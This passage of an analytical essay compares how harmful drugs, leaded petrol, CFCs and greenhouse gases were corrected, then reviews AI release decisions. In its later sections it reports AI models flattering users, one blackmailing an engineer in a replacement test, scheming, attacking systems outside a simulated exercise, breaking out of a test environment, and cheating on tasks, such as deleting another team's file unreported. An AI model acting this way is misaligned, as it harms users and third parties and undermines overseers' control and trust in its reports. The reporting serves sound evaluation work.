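In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) looked for every medicine that companies or regulators had taken off the market because of suspected harm. Almost all the withdrawals they found happened between 1953 and 2013. For each drug, they established when it went on sale, when somebody first reported the harmful reaction and when a country first withdrew it. The table gives the median for each interval between these dates, with the range covering the middle half of the drugs in brackets.

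| Interval | All 462 drugs | Drugs launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first reported reaction | 8 years (2–20) | 4 years (1–10) |
| First reported reaction to first withdrawal | 6 years (1–15) | 3 years (0–8) |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years (6–34) | 10 years (3–19) |

The middle row is the relevant one for correction. About a quarter of the drugs came off the market within a year of the first report, and about a quarter stayed on for at least 15 years after it. These times run only to the first withdrawal anywhere in the world, so any country that followed took at least as long.

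Doctors have become quicker to spot harmful reactions, but regulators have not clearly become quicker to act on them. Onakpoya and his co-authors found that the time from the first report of a harmful reaction to withdrawal did not consistently shorten among drugs launched after 1960. They also note that from 1985 onwards, more than 80% of withdrawals came within five years of the first report, compared with just over half for the whole period. Any such improvement may be partly an illusion, because a drug launched in 2005 could enter the data only if it was withdrawn within about eight years, so slower withdrawals of recent drugs are missing.

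Despite the delays, regulators often acted without proof of harm. In 71% of cases, the best evidence available before the withdrawal was case reports, in which doctors describe what happened to particular patients. Only 7% of withdrawals followed a randomised trial or a systematic review. A few alarming reports were sometimes enough, but authorities varied widely in how they responded to them.

Only 43 of the 462 drugs were withdrawn worldwide. Another 179 were withdrawn in just one country, and the remaining 240 in two or more. Onakpoya and colleagues had no record of where each drug was approved, so some of the 179 may never have been sold anywhere else. But differences in regulation clearly matter too. African countries withdrew 63 of the drugs and European countries 309, and the researchers cite a World Health Organization finding that only 4% of African nations had even moderately developed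 systems for monitoring drug safety. *Withdrawn medicines included in the essential medicines lists of 136 countries* reports that some governments recommend drugs that others have withdrawn.

The sample contains only drugs that were eventually withdrawn, so the six-year median measures how long withdrawal took when it happened, not how likely it was to happen. The sample leaves out drugs that regulators should have withdrawn but never did, and drugs that a stronger warning label made safe enough to keep. Fewer than 2% of the new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2011 were later withdrawn.

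Medicines are also a favourable case for quick withdrawal, because companies need a licence to sell them, doctors habitually report harm as part of their profession, and an authority can cancel the licence. Industries without those arrangements have often taken much longer to withdraw or restrict harmful products.

### How often warnings turn out to be right

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) is the best-known collection of slow responses to hazards. Its 14 case studies cover hazards such as asbestos, radiation and overfishing. A British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, described the harm from asbestos dust in 1898. The United Kingdom decided to ban white asbestos, the last type in use there, a hundred years later. By then asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year in Britain. A ban could not save most of the people already harmed, because the cancers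 take decades to develop.

The editors chose well-known hazards so that there would be enough evidence to judge how governments had dealt with them. All 14 were "false negatives", meaning that governments treated something as harmless until evidence of harm emerged. Most of the case authors had taken part in the events they described. Joe Farman, for example, who wrote the chapter on the ozone layer, had helped discover the hole in it. The European Environment Agency acknowledges both the choice of cases and the writers' involvement. Because of them, the volume is a good guide to how delay happens but not to how often. The agency's second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), took its topics from the advice of its editors, an advisory board, the agency's scientific committee and an academy of occupational health specialists. It too consists mostly of false negatives.

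A slow response is only a mistake if the warning was right, so the agency wanted examples of the opposite error. For the first volume it invited industry representatives to submit cases in which governments had acted on a false alarm, and none stood up. For the second, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched the literature and interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that somebody had described as false alarms or over-regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk did not exist. Counting the entries in their list of cases gives these totals:

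| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No government regulated it | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only one of several risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The remedy would have created another risk | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| A genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

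The American swine flu programme was the most harmful of the four. After an outbreak at an army base, the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against an epidemic that never came. It vaccinated 40 million people, some of whom died as a result. The other three were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and a decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned.

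Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, but their figures support that conclusion less strongly than the ratio of 28 to 4 suggests. Harmlessness is much harder to show than harm, so false alarms tend to be classed as unsettled. The MMR scare was a false alarm, but it counts as "unregulated" because governments rightly ignored it. Some verdicts are also debatable, such as classing the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, and Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently. The safest conclusion is that clear cases of governments regulating a nonexistent danger are rare, even in a list drawn largely from critics of regulation.

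Mazur's *True Warnings and False Alarms* reviews a less selective sample of 31 public controversies about the health risks of technology between 1948 and 1971. An earlier researcher had chosen them because the public was alarmed, regardless of what happened afterwards. Warnings that reached the press from scientists at orthodox institutions proved true more than twice as often as warnings from government officials or citizen advocates. Officials can therefore do better by considering a warning's source than by treating all warnings alike, and some of the delay in the medicines data may come from a reasonable effort to sort true warnings from false ones.

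That can't explain the longest delays, which continued after the science was reasonably clear. The European Environment Agency suggests in its preface to the first volume that a lack of political will mattered even more in these cases than a lack of trusted information.

### Leaded petrol, ozone and climate change

Three pollutants show how much the pace of correction can vary. Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, introduced one of them, lead, as a petrol additive and later helped to develop another, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which thinned the ozone layer.

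| | Leaded petrol | CFCs | Greenhouse gases |
|---|---|---|---|
| First clear warning to government or public | 1922 | 1974 | 1965 |
| Broad scientific agreement | Late 1970s | 1988 | 1980s to 1995 |
| First lasting binding limits | 1971 (West Germany), 1973 (United States) | 1977 (US aerosol ban), 1987 (treaty) | 1997 (treaty, in force from 2005) |
| Effective end | 2021 for road vehicles | 1996 in rich countries, 2010 elsewhere | None |

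The dates of scientific agreement are approximate because agreement forms gradually. The greenhouse column starts in 1965, when President Johnson's science advisers warned about carbon dioxide. It does not start with the 1896 calculation that Carlsmith mentions, because Svante Arrhenius, who made that calculation, thought a warmer climate would be pleasant.

#### Leaded petrol

Tetraethyl lead in petrol stopped engines from "knocking", which happens when fuel ignites too early. In 1922 the chemist Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would hang over busy streets. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, by Needleman and Gee, reports that when the Surgeon General asked General Motors about the danger, the company's engineer Thomas Midgley replied that the average street would probably contain too little lead to detect. He admitted that the company had no experimental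 data.

In October 1924, five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died of lead poisoning within days of one another, and 35 more had severe neurological symptoms. New York banned the sale of leaded petrol, and the Surgeon General called a conference for May 1925. At the conference, Frank Howard, representing the Ethyl Corporation, which made the lead additive, called the additive an "apparent gift of God". Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed.

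Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated. The committee had seven months and examined 252 people. It found no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that longer exposure might reveal harm and urged the government to keep studying the question. The government never did, and for the next 40 years the industry paid for all the research, most of it under the toxicologist Robert Kehoe. He found lead in people who did not work with it, including farmers in a remote Mexican village, and concluded that such amounts were natural and therefore harmless.

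The geochemist Clair Patterson showed in 1965 that this reasoning was wrong. Modern people carried roughly 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors, so Kehoe's supposedly unexposed subjects were contaminated too. Ethyl offered Patterson research money, which he refused, and he soon lost a long-standing contract with the Public Health Service.

The decisive push against leaded petrol came in 1970, when General Motors, which had sold its share of Ethyl eight years earlier, announced that it would fit its cars with catalytic converters to meet new air pollution rules. Lead ruins the platinum in a converter, so one of the country's largest companies now needed unleaded fuel. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered a gradual reduction in 1973 on health grounds. Ethyl and DuPont sued and won at first, but the agency won on appeal in 1976. Over the next four years, the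 amount of lead in American petrol fell by half and Americans' average blood lead level fell by 37%, according to Needleman and Gee.

Other countries took decades longer. According to *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), 117 countries still used leaded petrol in 2002. UNEP then ran a campaign that paid for technical help and refinery upgrades and overcame resistance from oil dealers and lead producers. Algeria was the last country to stop, in July 2021, 99 years after Clark's warning.

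Midgley himself had promoted alcohol as a clean anti-knock fuel in 1921, before his company invested in lead, so a lack of substitutes did not cause this delay. The harm was hard to see because lead lowered the IQ of millions of children by a few points each, which no doctor could detect in a single patient. The people who profited from lead also controlled the research that might have exposed the harm.

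#### The ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a theory that CFCs, then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Before anyone had observed any damage, American shoppers began to avoid aerosols, and in 1977 the United States moved to ban most CFC sprays, several years before most of Europe.

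Despite this quick start, manufacturers found new uses for CFCs, and by the mid-1980s world production had climbed back to about its earlier peak. In 1985 Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987 to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, although scientists had not yet confirmed the cause of the loss. Scientists confirmed it within months, and later amendments to the protocol required a complete phase-out.

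Several conditions helped countries restrict CFCs. People understood skin cancer, and satellite pictures of the ozone hole made the danger vivid. A small number of chemical companies made nearly all the CFCs. DuPont, the largest, had fought regulation for a decade, but it began supporting a treaty in 1986, when it could expect to sell the replacements. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change.

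DuPont was a major producer of both CFCs and lead petrol additives, and it sued to stop the lead phase-down. A concentrated industry is easier to regulate but also better organised to resist, and which matters more seems to depend on whether the producers can make money from the substitute. DuPont had a substitute ready for CFCs. According to Needleman, a DuPont representative told him that the company had declined to develop a safer petrol additive because its economists expected petrol sales to level off.

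Even this correction came too late to prevent damage to the ozone layer. CFCs remain in the atmosphere for decades, and scientists do not expect the layer over Antarctica to recover until around 2066.

#### Climate change

Governments responded to climate change at about the same time and in the same way, signing a framework treaty in 1992 and adding binding targets for rich countries in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. But carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry are now more than 60% above their 1990 level.

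Nearly all the conditions that helped countries restrict CFCs were missing for climate change. CFCs were a small part of the economy, while fossil fuels supplied most of its energy. Substitutes for fossil fuels were expensive until the price of solar panels fell by about 90% in the 2010s. The damage came slowly, and much of it fell on people far from the largest emitters. Oil, coal and car companies funded groups that disputed the science, such as the Global Climate Coalition, which operated from 1989 to 2002. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or exempt developing countries, and the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol.

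The response to climate change has been partially successful. The European Union has cut its emissions by more than a third since 1990, and cheap renewable power has made the worst projections less likely. Clean energy began to spread once it became profitable, even where governments were hostile to climate policy. The same thing happened with lead and CFCs, which suggests that cheap substitutes may do more than better warnings to help correct harm.

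### Restraint before a disaster

In all three of these histories, people were already using the product when the warnings came. Carlsmith also takes hope from technologies that people limited in advance or gave up. Those cases count against the two premises only if people strongly wanted the technology and still went without it, because it is easy to go without something nobody much wants.

In its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looks for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would mainly fall on others. These cases can show what such restraint looks like but not how common it is, because the project seeks out restraint, just as *Late lessons* sought out delay.

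**Recombinant DNA** research is the clearest example of scientists pausing their own work. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other leading biologists publicly asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms, because they might create new pathogens or cancer-causing bacteria. Berg later said that researchers everywhere complied. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the fears faded.

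Demand for these experiments was strong, with scientists competing to make human insulin in bacteria, and the rules made the work harder. In 1978 a Harvard team had to take its materials to a British biological weapons laboratory to find a secure enough facility, and it lost the race to a company whose synthetic genes fell outside the guidelines. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco used a piece of DNA before the authorities had approved it. The restraint was mostly successful, but the full pause lasted only months. It also involved only a few hundred specialists, who mostly depended on one government for funding.

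Dozens of countries banned **human reproductive cloning** soon after Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. No one has produced a confirmed human clone since. The bans are less impressive than they look, because they have faced little pressure. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and when Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, they implanted 79 embryos to get two healthy babies from their most successful method. Few parents would want to take such a risk when they have other ways to have a child.

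Scientists broadly agreed that nobody should yet create babies with edited genes, but in 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that he had done it. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and no one else is known to have done so.

**Nuclear power** is the example that Carlsmith and many others use. In the United States, the decline in new construction began before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, which people often blame for it. Hansen and Tickner recount that electricity companies had delayed or deferred most of their planned reactors by late 1975 and ordered only 11 more between 1975 and 1978. Fuel prices and inflation had drained the companies' finances, borrowing was expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected. Public opposition was only part of the cause.

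The economics were partly tied to the fear, since safety rules and legal challenges added to construction costs. But an industry that was already cancelling orders is not strong evidence of restraint. Better evidence comes from countries that, wisely or not, gave up valuable reactors they had already paid for. Austrians voted in 1978, by a margin of about one percentage point, not to switch on a finished plant at Zwentendorf. Germany closed eight reactors soon after the Fukushima accident of 2011 and its last three in April 2023, during an energy crisis. France and China kept their reactors, so the technology remained in use.

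AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws on case studies of nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials. Geoengineering means deliberately cooling the planet, for example by spreading reflective particles high in the atmosphere. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates the potential value of geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Opposition, much of it from scientists, has held back even small experiments, such as a planned balloon test that Harvard researchers abandoned in 2024.

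But the whole world would share that value, while any country that acted alone would take the blame for every drought that followed. Each actor's incentive is therefore much smaller than the total value. Even so, start-ups have begun to raise money for the idea. Challenge trials, which Aschenbrenner cited as evidence of excessive caution, are a better example of holding back despite a strong incentive, because governments badly wanted vaccines. But ethics committees had to approve any such trial, so caution needed no special effort.

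In most of these cases, restraint that meant giving up benefits lasted where a small group controlled access through money, licences or ethical approval. Such restraint was brief or depended on weak demand where anyone with the skill could go ahead.

### Rules that follow disasters

People who expect warning shots to prevent an AI catastrophe are relying on disasters to change the law, which they sometimes do. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent, which killed more than 100 people. Congress had been debating a drug safety bill since 1933, and in 1938 it passed a version that required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. In 1962 Congress also required proof that drugs worked, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. The United States had largely avoided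 the harm because an FDA reviewer kept the drug off the American market.

Both laws have lasted. In each case Congress was already discussing a bill before the public became angry, and an agency was ready to enforce it. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared how American politicians reacted to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found a similar pattern. Earthquakes led to more sustained attention to prevention than hurricanes did, partly because an organised group of scientists and engineers pressed for it. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 ended a deadlock of more than a decade over who should pay for spills, and Congress passed a law the next year.

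Self-interest can also make reforms last. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees explains that each company knew an accident at any plant could ruin all of them, so they had a reason to keep the inspections going after the public lost interest.

These examples, like the accident histories from other industries, are a biased sample, because scholars seldom write books about disasters that changed nothing. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin avoided this problem in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (2020) by comparing American states with and without a mass shooting over 25 years. A mass shooting led legislators to introduce about 15% more gun bills in the following year. Its effect on the laws that passed depended on which party controlled the legislature. A shooting increased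 the number of new laws loosening gun restrictions by 75% in states with Republican legislatures, but had no significant effect on the laws passed in states with Democratic ones.

Governments can also weaken rules after a crisis has passed. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), the law professor John Coffee described how voters demand strict financial rules after a crisis and then lose interest, while banks keep lobbying. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 and in 2018 exempted many mid-sized banks from its toughest requirements. One of those banks, Silicon Valley Bank, collapsed in March 2023.

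A disaster therefore seems most likely to produce lasting rules when its cause is obvious, a proposal already exists, and someone powerful benefits from keeping the rules. Researchers have not tested that combination across many kinds of disaster, and a disaster in a politically divided country may change little or even make matters worse.

### Late correction and no correction

Most of the harmful products in this record were eventually withdrawn or restricted. Regulators withdrew the drugs, drivers switched to unleaded petrol and factories stopped making CFCs. Cigarettes are an exception. Scientists had established by the early 1960s that smoking causes lung cancer, and taxes and advertising bans have since greatly reduced smoking in many countries, but it still kills millions of people a year. The record can't show what share of harmful products are never corrected, because researchers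 usually find cases by looking for a withdrawal or a ban.

Harm can also continue after a product is withdrawn. Lead stays in the soil and asbestos in the lungs, and an introduced species can reproduce and spread. In 1935, Australian sugar scientists imported about 100 cane toads from Hawaii to eat beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The entomologist Walter Froggatt warned that the toads might become a serious pest. The federal government stopped further releases for several months, then allowed them again under pressure from the sugar industry. The toads did little to control the beetles. They have since spread across much of northern and eastern Australia, where they poison native predators, and nobody knows how to remove them.

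The Australian government was warned and acted on the warning, but it could realistically have fixed the mistake only in the first few months. In the other cases, people could still stop the source of the harm even when they acted decades late.

The medicines data give a rough idea of how often regulators would have acted too late if each drug's harm had become irreversible at a fixed time after the first report. With a limit of one year, they would have been too late for as many as three-quarters of the 462 drugs. With six years the share would have been about half, and with 15 years about a quarter. Regulators might well have moved faster had they known of such a deadline, since many were weighing a suspected harm against a real benefit to patients and had no reason to hurry.

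## How AI companies have decided what to release

AI companies regularly decide whether to release systems that can plan and act on their own. These decisions are more like the ones the deployment premise describes than decisions to launch a drug or an aircraft are, although nobody has shown that any released system is misaligned in the sense defined earlier. Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from the companies, which choose what to test and publish and have an interest in looking careful.

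### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of a bad release. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem.

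The flaw came from training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes give an answer a thumbs-up because it agrees with them. OpenAI also changed the model's memory and how recent its data were. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

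OpenAI then ran its usual checks. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Staff who specialise in model behaviour also talked to it, and some thought it felt slightly off. They were mainly concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published rules for model behaviour discourage it, but the release checks included no test for it.

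Managers therefore had to weigh good quantitative results against the unease of a few experts. They chose to release the update, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Staff changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours, so the faulty update was gone roughly five days after the first users received it.

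The trial with users was unlikely to expose this flaw, because users like flattery, and the flattery partly caused the good result. Carlsmith worries about systems that do well in tests for the wrong reasons, and this was a simple example, although the model was not hiding anything.

The case supports the deployment premise, but only mildly. OpenAI overrode a warning, but the warning was vague and few people would have expected the danger to be serious. Like Thiokol before the *Challenger* launch, OpenAI resolved the uncertainty in favour of going ahead. Its account does not mention competitors. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, so the habit of shipping regular improvements may explain the decision just as well as competition does.

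The quick rollback counts against the premise that misaligned AI would go uncorrected, at least for systems like this one. OpenAI could roll the model back because it ran the model on computers it controlled and still had the old version. Users were also publicly posting examples of the flattery. A company can't roll back copies of a model once people have downloaded its weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it.

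Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed "a model that so clearly has different goals than they want for it". Those goals had nothing to do with gaining power, but OpenAI's release process had a gap that could matter for worse problems. Until then, the company had mostly used its tests for deception and hallucination to track progress, and seldom to decide whether to launch a model. It promised that such problems would in future be enough to stop a launch, even if the evidence was only a matter of judgment.

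### Shorter tests and late documents

Testers who are uneasy about a model need time to find out why. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to evaluate its newest models, down from months. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only two months into the tests. OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient. Automated tests quickly find the problems their designers thought of, so testing could have become more efficient even if testers had too little time to find other dangers.

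Companies usually describe their tests in a document called a *system card* or *model card*. In 2025, several were published late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August. That month, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the transparency promises it made at a 2024 international AI summit in Seoul. Google said it was keeping them.

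When a company publishes a document late, outside experts can't object before the launch, so there are fewer warnings that anyone could later say the company ignored. The delay doesn't prove that the company skipped the tests. A document published on time can also be incomplete. In November 2026, the independent evaluation group METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's own research.

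### Known flaws in models on the market

Anthropic received a much clearer warning than OpenAI's about Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. According to the company's system card, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found so much scheming in an early version that it advised against using the model, even inside Anthropic. Anthropic trained the model further before releasing it.

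The finished model still behaved badly in some tests. In one, it acted as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails showing that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. In one version, the model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave few other options. It considered such extreme behaviour rare and hard to provoke, and in June 2025 it said it had seen no evidence of similar behaviour in real use.

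This may be the best-documented release that resembles the one Carlsmith fears. Anthropic released the model knowing that, in a test, it had tried to stop people from replacing it. That behavior is closer to seeking power than flattery is. But the test was contrived, so it does not show that the model would seek power in real use. Anthropic's decision was reasonable if the scenario was as artificial as the company believed, though it could not be certain of this.

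The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found something similar in a newer model. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes AISI's tests of an OpenAI model before its public release. In a simulated cybersecurity exercise, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside the exercise more often than two earlier OpenAI models did, in some cases by tampering with software that the targets relied on. AISI had turned off the filters that normally block such activity, so the results do not show how often it would happen in ordinary use.

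#### How often agents cheat

The widest comparison of released models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures *reward hacking*, here meaning that an AI agent cheats on an ordinary task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the method. Each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. An agent can cheat by tampering with the scoring, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary it should respect. One agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it.

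Gray Swan tested 20 models, eight of which are in the table. Some of the table's figures come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
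| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gray Swan published these figures after the models were on sale, so they do not show what each developer knew at launch. But months earlier, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* had reported cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that in the institute's cybersecurity tests, all five models from OpenAI and Anthropic looked for ways round the rules, and some did things the rules explicitly prohibited. Developers have therefore been selling agents knowing that agents of this kind sometimes cheat.

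That is tolerating a known flaw, which is much weaker than what the deployment premise describes. An agent that deletes another team's file is using a bad method to finish its task. Deleting the file doesn't help it with other tasks or make it harder to switch off. The customer usually loses most, and can complain, check the work or buy a different product. A company could, without being inconsistent, sell an agent that cheats in half its runs and refuse to sell one that it believed would try to escape the company's control.

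The two kinds of behaviour may be related, however. InternetUA's report mentions research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. It also describes an incident in July in which OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to look for the answers to a test. If cheating often leads to more serious misbehaviour, companies that accept frequent cheating are taking a larger risk than the individual incidents suggest.

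OpenAI's low rates show that a developer can release a very capable agent that rarely cheats in these tests, so high rates are not simply a result of capability. Customers have a reason to prefer agents that do honest work, so competition could push cheating rates down, as it pushed software companies to fix security flaws. A low rate could also mean that a model recognises when it is being tested. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers can't train on them, but a capable model might still notice that a scenario is artificial.

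### Promises that depend on competitors

Google's history with chatbots is the clearest sign that a rival's launch can change a company's standards. By 2021 Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, but kept it from the public, partly because it worried about false and offensive answers. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google released its own chatbot, Bard, the following March. Bloomberg reported that employees who tested Bard had called it a "pathological liar" and that its advice on scuba diving could have killed someone. It also reported that the head of Google's AI principles team overruled a risk review that found Bard wasn't ready. She replied that senior leaders had made the decision and had approved only a limited experiment with warnings to users.

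Google's concerns in 2023 were much the same as before, but its competitive position had changed. It had also just seen millions of people accept a chatbot that made mistakes, which was a legitimate reason to think the risk was lower than it had assumed. Both probably influenced its decision.

Since then, the leading companies have written *safety frameworks*, which are published rules on the tests and safeguards required before they train or release a model. Several frameworks explicitly allow the company to take competitors' safeguards into account. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to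 remain more protective than the rival. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic made a firmer promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. But it added in a footnote that if a rival reached a dangerous level of ability without equivalent safeguards, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because Anthropic's own contribution to the total risk would be small. It would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

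The footnote's reasoning matches Carlsmith's discussion of externalities. If every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. The clauses also leave each company to judge its rivals, and a company that wants to launch has a reason to judge them harshly.

There is a decent argument for promising to be safe as long as others are safe. A similar strategy in the model by Han and colleagues starts with Safe and then copies the rival. Such a promise rewards careful rivals, and it is easier to believe than a promise to stop no matter what happens. But it works only if companies can see what their rivals are doing, and late or missing documents make that harder.

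#### Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains that earlier versions had committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The new version dropped that commitment. Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem, since catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do, and a developer that slows down alone falls behind.

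Semafor reported one executive's explanation that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member wrote of no longer "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) described the policy as voluntary and said it had learned a lot about the policy's benefits and shortcomings from more than two years of experience.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies more on publication than on fixed limits. It includes a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review of those reports. Anthropic kept an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors" in the version that took effect in July. TIME reported that the company still promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

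This is strong evidence that competition weakens safety promises, because Anthropic gave competition as its reason. It is weaker evidence about what the company would do with a model it believed to be dangerous. Anthropic never had to pause under the old promise, so nobody knows whether it would have kept it. By the end of that year, the company had held back several models without being required to.

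#### Scores for keeping promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on how well they had kept promises they made to the US government in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The scores depend on what companies disclosed, so a company with good security that said nothing about it would also score zero.

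The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, graded seven companies in July 2025. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The grades reflect the judgment of a panel chosen by a campaigning organisation, but the low marks for planning are consistent with how little the companies have published about those plans.

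Both exercises measure companies' promises and reporting, which are easier to observe than their decisions about what to release. A company can keep every reporting promise and still release something dangerous, and one that publishes little may have cancelled a dangerous project in private.

### Decisions to hold back

#### Claude Mythos Preview and Kimi K3.1 Pro

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because it was so much better than earlier models at hacking. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software first. In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear gain in its ability to find them. Anthropic's chief executive,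 Dario Amodei, later called the model perhaps the most emblematic example of AI's power and risks.

Anthropic gave up sales it could have made immediately, but the restriction was short. On 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

The Chinese company Moonshot took a different precaution with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web reported that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the precaution eliminated about a sixth of the improvement in the score. Moonshot made the weights public in November and could not withdraw them after that.

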